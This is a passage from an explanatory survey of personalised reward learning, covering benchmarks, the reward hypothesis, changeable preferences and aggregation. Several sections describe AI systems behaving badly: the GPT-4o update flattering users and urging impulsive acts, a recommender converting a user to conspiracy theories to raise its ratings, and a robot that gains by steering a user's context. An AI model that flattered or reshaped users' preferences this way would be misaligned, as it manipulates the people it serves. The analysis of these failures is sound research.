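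A system may also be unjustifiably confident about which group Gita belongs to. Suppose one group's reward gives her ten choices a probability of 0.0001 and the only other group's gives them 0.000001. If the groups are equally large, the expectation step puts her in the better-fitting one with 99% confidence. Yet choosing by coin flip would produce the same ten choices with a probability of about 0.001, ten times higher than under the better-fitting group's reward. A developer can compare the groups with chance in this way for every user. When chance fits better, as it does for Gita, the system should set the group rewards aside and ask the user more questions.

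## How well do personalised rewards work, and what do they cost?

A personalised reward can improve on a pooled one only where people disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the best accuracy that people's consistency allows. Suppose a pooled model correctly predicts 65% of Ana's choices, and even a perfect model could predict only 80% because her attention sometimes lapses. Personalisation can then add at most 15 percentage points.

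### Disagreement between users

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. The last column of the table shows how often a user's preference matches the majority's, from the user who agrees least often to the user who agrees most often.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | Match with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated personas | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
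| Reddit summaries | 5 human annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 existing reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS, whose designers built in opposite tastes. When users disagreed strongly, the methods differed in accuracy by up to 36%. On the Reddit summaries, nearly all methods did about equally well. The small gains on PRISM described earlier fit this pattern.

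Average results can obscure how well a model serves the people who need personalisation most. One PersonalLLM user agrees with the majority only 33% of the time, and the pooled model served this user badly. A separate reward model trained on that user's choices solved the problem, but a model that shared data between users solved it only partly. Separate models generally did well in this test because each user supplied thousands of choices.

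### Choices per user

New users supply far fewer choices. Dong and colleagues gave several methods 30, 100 or 300 choices from each new PersonalLLM user. The best method, group preference optimisation, trains a network to predict a person's choices from a few examples, and it came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on each user's full data. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the pooled model.

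Even fewer choices may give some benefit. *P-GenRM* (2026) tested a reward model on choices people had made on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. Accuracy was 59.8% with one example per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Three choices can hardly determine a person's weights, so the model probably uses them to match the person to a kind of taste it has already learned. *PersRM-R1* (2025) also found that extra personal examples improved every model it tested.

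It is hard to say where the benefit ends for real people, because PRISM has many users who each made few choices, while the Reddit data that Cai and colleagues used has about 3,750 choices per person but covers only 40 people.

### Users built from rubrics

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gets around the shortage of recorded choices by constructing its own. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a collection that also contains each user's earlier posts and a rubric. The rubric lists about five points that an answer should cover for that user, such as communication with a supervisor. Gemini-3-Flash, a language model, writes one answer that covers the points and another that avoids them. A reward model is correct if it scores the first answer higher.

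Five annotators rated the answers to all 2,830 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. For coverage of the personal points, the preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5, depending on the subject area. The annotators also rated the rejected answers as less helpful in general (4.30 to 4.55, against 4.89 to 4.97 for the preferred ones), although Ma and colleagues conclude that the pairs differ only in personal fit.

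The best accuracy without the rubrics was 75.94%, which Gemini-3-Flash reached in one of the three subject areas. It had no information about the user, so this figure measures how far personal fit coincides with general quality. With the rubrics, the same model reached 98% to 99%. Its scores may also be higher because it wrote the answers.

Information about users was surprisingly hard to use. Adding ten of a user's earlier posts to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often improved a little, when another model first turned the posts into a predicted rubric.

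Style also complicates the results. A simple classifier given only words such as "the" and "of" picked the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time after training on part of the benchmark. The personalised reward models that Ma and colleagues trained on other data, using a language model with 8 billion parameters, scored between 49% and 68%. Each user appears only once, so the benchmark can't test whether a reward model learns from someone's choices.

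### From benchmark accuracy to better answers

A higher score on the benchmark is useful only if it leads to better answers. Ma and colleagues tested six reward models in two ways. The first was best-of-16 sampling, in which a small language model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. The second was reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. Another language model then scored the answers against the user's rubric. The table shows averages across the three subject areas.

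| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Score, best of 16 | Score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

InternLM2-7B came first on all three measures, but the model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both best-of-16 sampling and reinforcement learning. Across the six models, the rank correlation with benchmark accuracy was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two older personalised benchmarks did worse, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.14. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor, which seems premature because a random ordering of six models would produce a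 correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

Training with two of the reward models made the language model worse, possibly because the researchers had switched off the usual penalty for diverging from the original model.

### Preferences for robots

For robots, a simulator can record whether the behaviour fitted the preference. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds 37 preferences to an existing set of simulated household tasks. Eight concern motion, such as keeping away from the stove. Fourteen concern how to perform a step, such as picking up a mug by its handle. The other fifteen are facts about a user that affect the choice of object, such as liking dairy products. Fifteen people rated the preferences' plausibility at an average of 8.35 out of 10, but the preferences were not their own.

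The benchmark has 312 tasks, some of them without a preference. A satisfaction score measures how well the robot met the preference and is zero whenever the robot fails the task. The table shows results for π0.5, the strongest of six robot models.

| Training and test | Task success | Preference satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training, motion | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| No preference training, way of performing a step | 100% | 25.0% |
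| No preference training, facts about the user | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Preference training, familiar layouts | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Preference training, new layouts | 37.5% | 28.4% |

Before training on preferences, the robot usually did the job but ignored how the user wanted it done. Training fixed this in familiar rooms but not in new ones. A robot that had learned two preferences separately satisfied both together in only 25.0% of trials.

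These robots imitate demonstrations and receive the preference in words. The results show how well a robot can carry out a preference it is given, but don't test whether it could learn a reward from a person's behaviour.

### Were the users real?

Nobody in either benchmark judged a result made for them, mainly because collecting people's answers takes so long. *PowerLens* (2026), which presents a system for adjusting phone settings, needed the preferred values of 18 settings in 720 situations. At 15 minutes per situation, people would have taken 180 hours to provide these values, so *PowerLens* used a language model to help generate them instead.

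The kinds of user in these studies support different conclusions.

| Kind of user | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated persona | P-SOUPS, PersonalLLM | Whether a method can recover a known preference | Whether anyone has such preferences |
| User built from a rubric | Personalized RewardBench | Whether a reward model recognises an answer that meets stated needs | Whether the user would have chosen that answer |
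| Persona with human judges | *PersonaFeedback* (2025) | Whether people agree on what would suit a described person | Whether the person described would agree |
| Person with recorded choices | PRISM, Reddit summaries | Whether a reward predicts what somebody chose | Whether they would like what the reward produces |
| Person who returns | PRISM-X | Whether people prefer a model trained on their own choices | Whether it is good for them in the long run |

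Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding of these tests in *PRISM-X*. They invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four versions of a language model, without saying which was which. Two of the versions had trained on everybody's PRISM choices using direct preference optimisation, which doesn't need a separate reward model. Only one of them also had a set of learned numbers for each user.

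| Version | Favourite after one answer | Rating out of 100, compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on choices, with personal numbers | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Trained on choices, pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Most of the gain came from training on people's choices rather than from the personal numbers, which added 1.46 points, a small but statistically significant difference. Changing tastes probably don't explain the small size of this difference, since 92% of participants said their written preferences from 2023 still applied. Answer length explains part of the pattern, because people favoured longer answers and the version with the description in its prompt wrote the shortest ones. The personal version kept a significant advantage over the unmodified model after Kirk and colleagues adjusted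 for length.

They also had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. On average, these simulated users ranked the four versions much as the real people did, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 in two set-ups. But the simulated users predicted individual favourites poorly. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite 40.1% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations, and 32.3% of the time when it held its own. Guessing would give 25%. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

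In one set-up, the simulated users also ranked the pooled version above the personal one. A researcher who relied on them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about personalisation, even though the overall correlation was 0.99.

Giving a simulated user more biographical detail may not help. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that personas with demographics and personality produced much the same preferences as personas without any features.

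In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used real conversations to test systems that describe a user in words. Three annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better than generic ones. Language models rated the same answers more highly, and several gave extra credit for phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". However, the annotators were judging on behalf of other people, and their ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.33. Reward models trained on these ratings correlated with them at about 0.3, so the models' errors are hard to separate from the annotators' disagreements.

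### Rewards for agreement

Even an accurate prediction of what users will rate highly can be a bad reward. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

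The training reward combined several signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Most internal tests and a trial with a small number of users had good results, but no test before release specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. In a shorter account published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

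These ratings came from users in general, so the episode is evidence about rewards based on ratings, not personalised ones. A personalised reward might make the problem worse, because it could learn which of her opinions Ana likes to hear repeated. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes added to the sycophancy, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

In a controlled experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a language model scored the conversations on scales from 1 to 10. The two versions trained on people's choices, one personal and one pooled, scored 0.50 points higher than the others for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for presenting themselves as a friend. Kirk and colleagues grouped those two versions for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether personalisation adds to the effect. Among answers of equal length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with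 a rating 2.25 points higher.

### Losses in safety and general ability

Dong and colleagues also measured what they call a personalization tax. They took a reward model that already recognised safe and well-reasoned answers, trained it further on one user's choices at a time, and repeated the original tests. Safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20% after training on P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM. They hardly changed after training on the Reddit summaries, where personalisation also brought little improvement.

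The serious losses occurred only with simulated users. They were measured against the model before the extra training, and a pooled model trained on the same choices might have lost just as much. The tests covered chat quality, reasoning and safety, but not factual accuracy.

Robots can lose general ability too. When Li and colleagues trained a robot first on ordinary tasks and then on preferences, its success rate on tasks without a preference was only 52.3%. Mixing the two kinds of training kept the rate at 91.0% but made motion preferences harder to learn.

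### What a reward reveals about its owner

The weights that predict Ana's choices may also reveal things she didn't mean to disclose. If she always prefers recipes without sugar, a program could infer that she has an illness. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues were wary of this kind of inference. On average, they rated the acceptability of methods that use stated preferences or ratings at 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from other data. They found physiological responses and psychological characteristics the least acceptable sources.

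Models can also draw false inferences about users. Zhang and colleagues had a language model list users' lasting traits from their conversations. The share of traits that annotators found problems with was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. In about half of the uncertain cases, the model had generalised too far, for example by concluding that a user was learning French because they had asked for one translation. It also attributed a fictional job applicant's five years of marketing experience to a user.

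A small classifier trained on the annotators' judgements could catch many of these errors. In a test on 250 traits, sending the doubtful ones back for revision raised the share people accepted from 58% to over 90%. This protects users from false descriptions but doesn't help those who don't want an accurate one.

### Personal rewards inside shared limits

A common proposal is to use personal rewards only to choose among answers that meet a standard shared by all users. One way to do this is to multiply the personal reward by a weight λ and add it to the shared reward, much as character training adds a reward for warmth to one for usefulness. Another is to rule out every answer whose shared reward falls below a threshold, then use the personal reward to choose from the rest.

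Suppose Ana asks about a rash plan to quit her job. A flattering answer has a shared reward of 0.2 and a personal reward of 0.9, and a candid one has 0.8 and 0.4. If the personal reward is weighted by λ = 1, the candid answer wins by 1.2 to 1.1, but with λ = 2 the flattering one wins by 2.0 to 1.6. Requiring a shared reward of at least 0.5 excludes the flattering answer whatever λ is. Like the filter that excludes routes near Ana's laptop, this threshold can leave nothing to choose from.

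The GPT-4o episode shows how the weighted sum can fail, since new signals reduced the influence of the one that had restrained sycophancy. A threshold alone would not have helped, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test to apply it to. The company has since promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release. This threshold applies to the whole model, so individual answers can still be weak if the model passes overall.

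The shared standard also has to be based on something other than popularity. The personalised version in PRISM-X was trained partly on a loss for a generic user, which ties it to what people in general prefer. This doesn't protect against flattery if most people reward it.

LIBERO-PeRM includes a small test of whether a robot follows a shared rule to put the task first when a user's preference is incompatible with the task. The robot completed the task in 33.3% of these trials, followed the preference instead in 29.2%, and did neither in 37.5%. Li and colleagues describe the rule as a scoring convention, so the result shows how a robot behaves when its designers have not trained it to follow the rule.

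## Can a fixed reward function represent a person?

Every method described so far assumes that a person has a reward function, even if it is hard to find. The general form of this assumption is the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. It holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received at each step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the conditions a person's preferences must meet for this to be true.

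### Five conditions on preferences

Like Amir and colleagues, they represent a goal as a ranking of histories (whole courses of events) and of gambles between histories. The ranking must satisfy five axioms.

| Axiom | What the person must do | A taste that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Rank any two prospects, or find them equally good | Having no view on which of two very different careers is better |
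| Transitivity | Prefer curry to salad if they prefer curry to pasta and pasta to salad | Choosing the cheaper meal when prices are close to each other, and the better meal otherwise |
| Independence | Keep their ranking of two prospects when both come with the same chance of a third | Wanting the fastest delivery that keeps the overall chance of a spill below 5% |
| Continuity | Find some odds at which a gamble between the best and the worst outcome is as good as the middle one | Refusing any risk of coffee on the laptop, however small |
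| Temporal γ-indifference | Rank possible futures in the same order whatever has just happened | Wanting variety from one day to the next |

Ana's spill limit violates independence, even though it seems sensible. Suppose the fast route spills coffee 8% of the time and the slow route never does. Ana prefers the slow route because the fast one exceeds her limit. But if the robot tosses a coin each time to choose between them, the chance of a spill is 4%, which is within her limit, and the coffee arrives sooner on average, so she prefers the coin toss to always taking the slow route. Under independence, if she prefers the slow route to the fast one, she must also prefer always taking the slow route to the coin toss.

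The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility. Anyone who satisfies them ranks prospects by the expected value of some utility u, which gives every history a number. A reward follows immediately, as the change in utility at each step:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is history h followed by step t. This reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, so computing it may require a complete memory.

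The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. If A and B are two possible futures, going through the same step t before either of them must change the difference in utility by a fixed factor:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The step may shrink the difference but not reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five axioms hold if and only if

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

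where r depends only on the latest step. This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount can vary with the step. A ten-hour flight, for example, could discount what follows more than a short walk does. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) likewise finds that a reward alone may be too little, and that some preferences also need a multiplier.

That paper also points out that a much weaker version of the hypothesis is easy to satisfy. A reward of 1 for the action a policy prescribes and −1 for any other action makes an agent follow that policy. But like a stored route, this reward gives no guidance when the best option is unavailable.

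People violate the first four axioms in many experiments. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* replies that having a goal is different from pursuing it well, so someone with a coherent goal may still behave incoherently. On this view, the experiments don't refute the theorem, but that doesn't show that people's goals are coherent.

### A week of dinners

Carla's taste in food breaks the fifth axiom. A single curry is worth 1.2 to her and a plate of pasta 1.0, but she loses 0.5 if she eats the same dish two days running. After a curry, a second curry brings her total to 1.2 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 1.9, and pasta brings it to 2.2. Curry is ahead by 0.2 before the first dinner and behind by 0.3 after it, so the factor γ would have to be −1.5, which the axiom doesn't allow. An agent maximizing a reward that depends only on today's dish would serve her curry every night.

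Adding yesterday's dinner to the state fixes this. The reward can then be Carla's liking for today's dish, minus 0.5 if it matches yesterday's. Over seven days, alternating between the dishes and starting with curry gives a total reward of 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 1.0 = 7.8, while curry every night gives 7 × 1.2 − 6 × 0.5 = 5.4.

The number of states depends on how much the robot has to remember. With ten dishes, recording yesterday's dinner multiplies the number of states by ten. If Carla wants no dish twice in any seven days, the robot needs the last six dinners in order, which gives up to a million combinations. If she only minds repeats between Monday and Sunday, the robot only needs to record which dishes she has eaten that week, which gives at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A designer who understands her taste can therefore use much less memory, but a program that has to learn it from her choices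 starts with many more possible rewards and no more data.

Some preferences are harder to summarise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of keeping a promise and wanting one's life to make sense as a story. A robot can record that it made a promise, but it is unclear what it should record about the story.

Memory also can't repair violations of the other axioms. Suppose chance gives an agent 0 or 1 points, and the agent can then add 0 or 1 more. If its designer wants a high average but strongly dislikes variance, the agent should add 1 after getting 0 and add 0 after getting 1, so that the total is always 1. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats this as another violation of the fifth axiom, and a reward can produce the behaviour once the state includes the first result. But a penalty on variance also breaks independence, because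 variance is a property of a whole gamble, not of any single history. The enlarged state therefore gives the right choice here but doesn't reproduce the designer's full ranking.

### People who cannot rank their options

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI researchers treat preferences as more basic than they are. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons when they need to decide, and sometimes they can't finish doing so. For example, someone may have to choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. They may prefer neither option and yet not find them equally good.

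A small bonus helps distinguish such a gap from indifference. If the two countries were exactly equal for this person, an extra 100 euros for moving would decide the choice, but it would not if the person's preferences had a gap. A reward function cannot represent a gap because it assigns numbers to the options, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that accepting the reward hypothesis excludes goals with incomparable options or incommensurable values, meaning values that have no common scale.

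The rate of exchange in a reward can vary, since a feature can level off with distance. The objection therefore applies only if a person has no rate at all, for instance because they have never decided how much political freedom is worth in money.

Some philosophers argue that a rational person must not have such gaps, because others could exploit them. Suppose Carla has a job offer in Lyon with a 100-euro bonus and can't rank it against an offer in Oslo. She swaps Lyon for Oslo, then swaps Oslo for the Lyon job without the bonus, which she also can't rank against Oslo. She has lost 100 euros through two swaps that each seemed acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a reply by Thornley and Petersen, on which Carla can adopt the rule of never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, and so refuse the second swap. The reply seems right, but it makes her choices depend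 on which options she has turned down, so an agent that follows the rule on her behalf needs memory here too.

Preferences also depend on role and context. A woman may weigh punctuality differently as a manager than as a mother. When people compare a chatbot's responses for training, they usually judge how good each one is as an answer rather than how good it would be for their lives. A reward learned from those judgements may therefore be a poor guide to their preferences in other settings.

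### Can richer rewards absorb these cases?

A defender of reward functions can add the context c as an input, giving R(s, c). Ana's robot can then have one set of weights for work and another for leisure, but this creates a new problem if the robot can influence the context. Suppose it receives a reward of 0.9 an hour when Ana relaxes and 0.5 when she works. Eight hours of leisure are worth 7.2 and eight hours of work 4.0, so the robot gains by persuading her to stay at home, even though the two sets of weights were never meant to express a preference between working and relaxing.

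Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that such an agent should rank outcomes only within a given schedule of contexts. It would try to do well at whatever Ana is doing, but would not rank her working day against her day off. Leaving its preferences incomplete in this way would remove any reason to push her towards either. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to build this at scale.

Intervals can represent gaps in a person's ranking. If staying in the democratic country scores between 4 and 7 and leaving scores between 5 and 6, the intervals overlap, and an assistant should explain both options without recommending one. If leaving scored between 8 and 9, it could recommend leaving. An assistant could also keep a separate score for each value and combine the scores only where the person is willing to. Both approaches are useful, but neither is a reward function in the sense of the hypothesis,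 because neither gives every outcome a single number.

Richer rewards can therefore represent memory and context if the designer knows what to record, but they can't represent incomplete rankings. This limit matters less for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people can usually settle the trade-offs in buying groceries or planning a trip, and carrying a mug is at least as narrow. For an assistant that advises on emigration, where the trade-offs are harder to settle, they would train it to meet an agreed standard for good assistants, which includes leaving hard choices to the user.

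### Do people have reward functions at all?

The axioms concern whether a reward function could describe a person's preferences, which it can do even if nothing in the person's brain computes it. Whether brains do compute one is a separate question. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin defines a human reward function as an innate disposition to treat some stimuli as good or bad for the purpose of learning. It would include food and injury, but not books or particular friendships, because people have to learn to value those.

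Butlin gives reasons to doubt that such a function exists or is unique. Psychologists widely accept that people learn values through several systems, and these may use different rewards. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of human choice. Even if the function exists, it may be a bad target for an AI system. If rewards are signals inside the body, stimulating the brain directly could produce a life full of reward that few people would call good. But people may find learning itself rewarding, in which case a high-reward life would at least include knowledge and developed abilities.

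People also seem to set goals for themselves. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes an experiment in which children entered a room with pencils on the wall, some within easy reach and some that required a jump. Most children who were told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, but children who were told to play behaved differently. Gershman proposes that people choose goals that promise to go better than they expect:

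U = V − V̂,

where V is what the person would actually gain from pursuing a goal and V̂ is their present estimate. If a familiar crossword is worth 0.8 and Ben expects 0.8, U is 0. If learning the guitar is worth 0.5 and he expects only 0.2, U is 0.3, so he picks up the guitar although the crossword is worth more. Once he has learned what the guitar is worth, its attraction by this measure disappears too.

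Gershman notes that one can always rewrite such an agent as an ordinary one with a larger state, so the proposal doesn't refute the reward hypothesis. Its advantage is partly computational, since an agent that has settled on a goal can plan in a much smaller space. The proposal also suggests that a robot serving Ben may benefit more from learning how he chooses goals than from learning his current goal.

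*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) offers a different account of what a robot should learn. It starts with a test in which children see two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receive the one they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. A method that relies on choices would infer that they want fewer treats.

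On Sotala's account, a human value is a concept that carries a pleasant or unpleasant feeling. The brain groups situations that have led to similar rewards, and the feeling attached to a group indicates what to expect from it. If Ana once ruined a laptop with coffee, she may now dislike the idea of a hot drink near electronics, and this feeling could extend to her first camera. Feelings also change with circumstances. Rats usually dislike very salty water but come to like it when their bodies lack salt.

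This account explains how a person's values could extend to new situations, which a bare list of choices does not. But Sotala acknowledges that it is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own considered wishes. He also focuses on what people like and largely sets aside what they merely want, a choice he calls a conjecture. The account is therefore more a direction for research than an alternative engineers could use now.

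### When the agent can change the user's taste

Carla's appetite for curry changes predictably, and a larger state can describe it. The problem is harder when the agent can change what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses θ for a person's cognitive state, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and gives each θ its own reward function R_θ. The agent's actions affect both the world and θ.

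Their main example is Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and scores it −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, ten days of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so an agent that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him. By his original standards, the same ten days are worth −1,000.

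Adding θ to the state does not solve this, because if the reward at each step is R_θ for Bob's current θ, the total is still 800. Designers have to decide which version of Bob should judge the outcome, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so.

| Objective | Who judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | The agent gains by making the person easier to please |
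| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Any change is acceptable if the person approves of it afterwards |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | The agent may resist later changes of mind |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the agent | The agent cannot help the person to develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person as they are, provided that the agent leaves their development unchanged | Doing nothing may be the only option |
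| Myopic reward | The person at the next step only | The agent ignores later harm |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers right | Somebody has to choose that version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become, all of whom must do at least as well as if the agent did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Using a person's initial reward can also lead the agent to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would come to hate the life. An agent that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there while he is miserable.

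Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning are closest to real-time reward, and that standard RLHF is close to final reward because people judge a response after reading it. This would give a chatbot a reason to flatter users, as the updated GPT-4o did.

Shortening the agent's planning horizon helps only in some cases. Over two days, the agent gains nothing by converting Bob (−100 + 100 = 0). But clickbait brings reward immediately, and only an agent that looks further ahead will account for users losing trust in it.

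We can't tell from the numbers alone whether influence is acceptable. The same −100 followed by +100 a day could describe a pupil who hates his first piano lesson and then comes to love playing. Carroll and colleagues reach the same conclusion by changing the story in their examples, and they doubt that any single objective will suit every case. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

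### Preferences about one's own preferences

The difference between Bob and the piano pupil may be that the pupil wanted to become someone who enjoys the piano. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's standard example of such a second-order preference is an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. A reward function can include this preference by treating the craving as part of the state and penalizing it. An agent with that reward function would help the addict quit, but it would get the same reward for removing the craving by force. Sotala suggests also applying the person's values to the agent's own actions, so that it may alter somebody's mind only by methods that are acceptable under their present values.

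Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn this kind of restriction into a control problem. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values, all of which can change through interaction. The agent tries to improve the person's estimated well-being, but only by means that satisfy constraints on how it changes them. One constraint limits conflict between the layers:

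Σ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε,

where D measures how much the layers disagree at time t about what to do, and ε is the highest total allowed. As a simple illustration, Ana's short-term wants would choose fries 80% of the time, while her commitment to health would choose them 20% of the time. If D is the difference, 0.6, and γ is 1, three such evenings add up to 1.8. With ε = 1, the assistant would have to reduce the conflict, perhaps by suggesting a healthy meal that she also craves.

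But it could also reduce the conflict by persuading her to stop caring about her health. A further constraint requires that she not regret the course of events, judged by her final preferences. This constraint has the same weakness as the final reward in the table, since a fully converted Bob regrets nothing and feels no inner conflict. Kanwal and Tran also want influence to respect the truth and exclude manipulation, and any protection for Bob would have to come from those requirements. They present the formalism as a sketch and leave much of the measurement open, including how an assistant would observe the layers.

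Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the argument about planners and rewards described earlier, has proposed building a single utility function for a person despite these conflicts. His 2019 research agenda starts with partial preferences, which are comparisons people make in their mental models between situations that differ in only a few respects. The method would collect these comparisons, estimate their strength and combine them, using the person's preferences about preferences to adjust the weights and help settle contradictions.

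For example, Ana might prefer fries to salad for taste, with a strength of 3, and salad to fries for health, with a strength of 2. The sum favours fries by 1. If she also wishes that cravings had half as much influence on her, the taste strength falls to 1.5, and the sum favours salad by 0.5. But she may also wish not to be overruled about small pleasures, and then somebody has to decide how to combine the two wishes.

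Armstrong aims for an adequate synthesis and doesn't claim that only one answer is correct. This seems the right aim, because Sotala observes that the order in which people work through their dilemmas may affect the conclusions they reach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object that the method fills gaps that Ana may have good reason to leave open. She might accept this for her dinners but refuse it for a decision to emigrate. A designer who used the method would need to show her which conflicts it had settled for her, and to repeat the synthesis when her preferences changed.

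## How can the rewards of many people be combined?

Suppose Ana and Ben share a kitchen and a robot that has to clean it once a day. The robot may have learned a separate reward for each of them, but it can only do one thing at a time, so it needs a way to combine the two rewards. Theorists call this aggregation, and the simplest method is to add the rewards up.

| Time | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ben's scores multiplied by ten |
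|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Afternoon | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Evening | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The sum favours the afternoon. Multiplying Ben's scores by ten doesn't change his ranking, and a robot that served only Ben would behave exactly as before. But the evening now has a much higher combined reward than the afternoon.

### Finding a common scale

A reward learned from choices has a scale, but the scale partly reflects how consistently a person chooses. Suppose Ana picks the morning over the evening 73% of the time, and Ben picks the evening over the morning 95% of the time. A program that assumes β = 1 for both infers a reward gap of 1.0 for Ana and 2.9 for Ben. Ben may care three times as much, or he may have answered more carefully. The program picks the evening in either case, because the evening beats the afternoon whenever Ben's gap is more than 1.5 times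 Ana's.

Designers can instead convert everyone's scores to a standard scale. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) mentions three conversions common in voting theory.

| Normalisation | Rule | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unit range | Each person's best option gets 1 and their worst gets 0 | Someone who hardly cares counts as much as someone who cares a great deal |
| Unit sum | Each person's scores are at least 0 and add up to 1 | Someone who likes one option can give it 1, but someone who likes two equally can give each only 0.5 |
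| Approval | Each option gets either 1 or 0 | A favourite counts no more than an option that is barely acceptable |

All three undo the multiplication by ten. But unit range can make the result depend on an option that nobody wants. Suppose the robot could also clean at night, which Ana scores at −1 and Ben at 0. Rescaling changes Ana's scores for morning, afternoon and evening to 1, 0.8 and 0.5, while Ben's stay at 0, 0.6 and 1. The evening then beats the afternoon by 1.5 to 1.4, although neither has changed their mind about those two times.

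No normalisation measures how much the cleaning time matters to each person. A designer who picks one is making a moral decision as well as a technical one, because they are deciding how much influence each person should have.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding rewards in 1955. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies it to artificial agents. Harsanyi's theorem has two conditions:

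- Each person's preferences, and the combined preferences, satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity).
- If every person is indifferent between two prospects, the combined preferences are indifferent too.

The combined value of any prospect p must then be a weighted sum,

V(p) = c + w₁V₁(p) + w₂V₂(p) + …,

with the same weights in every situation.

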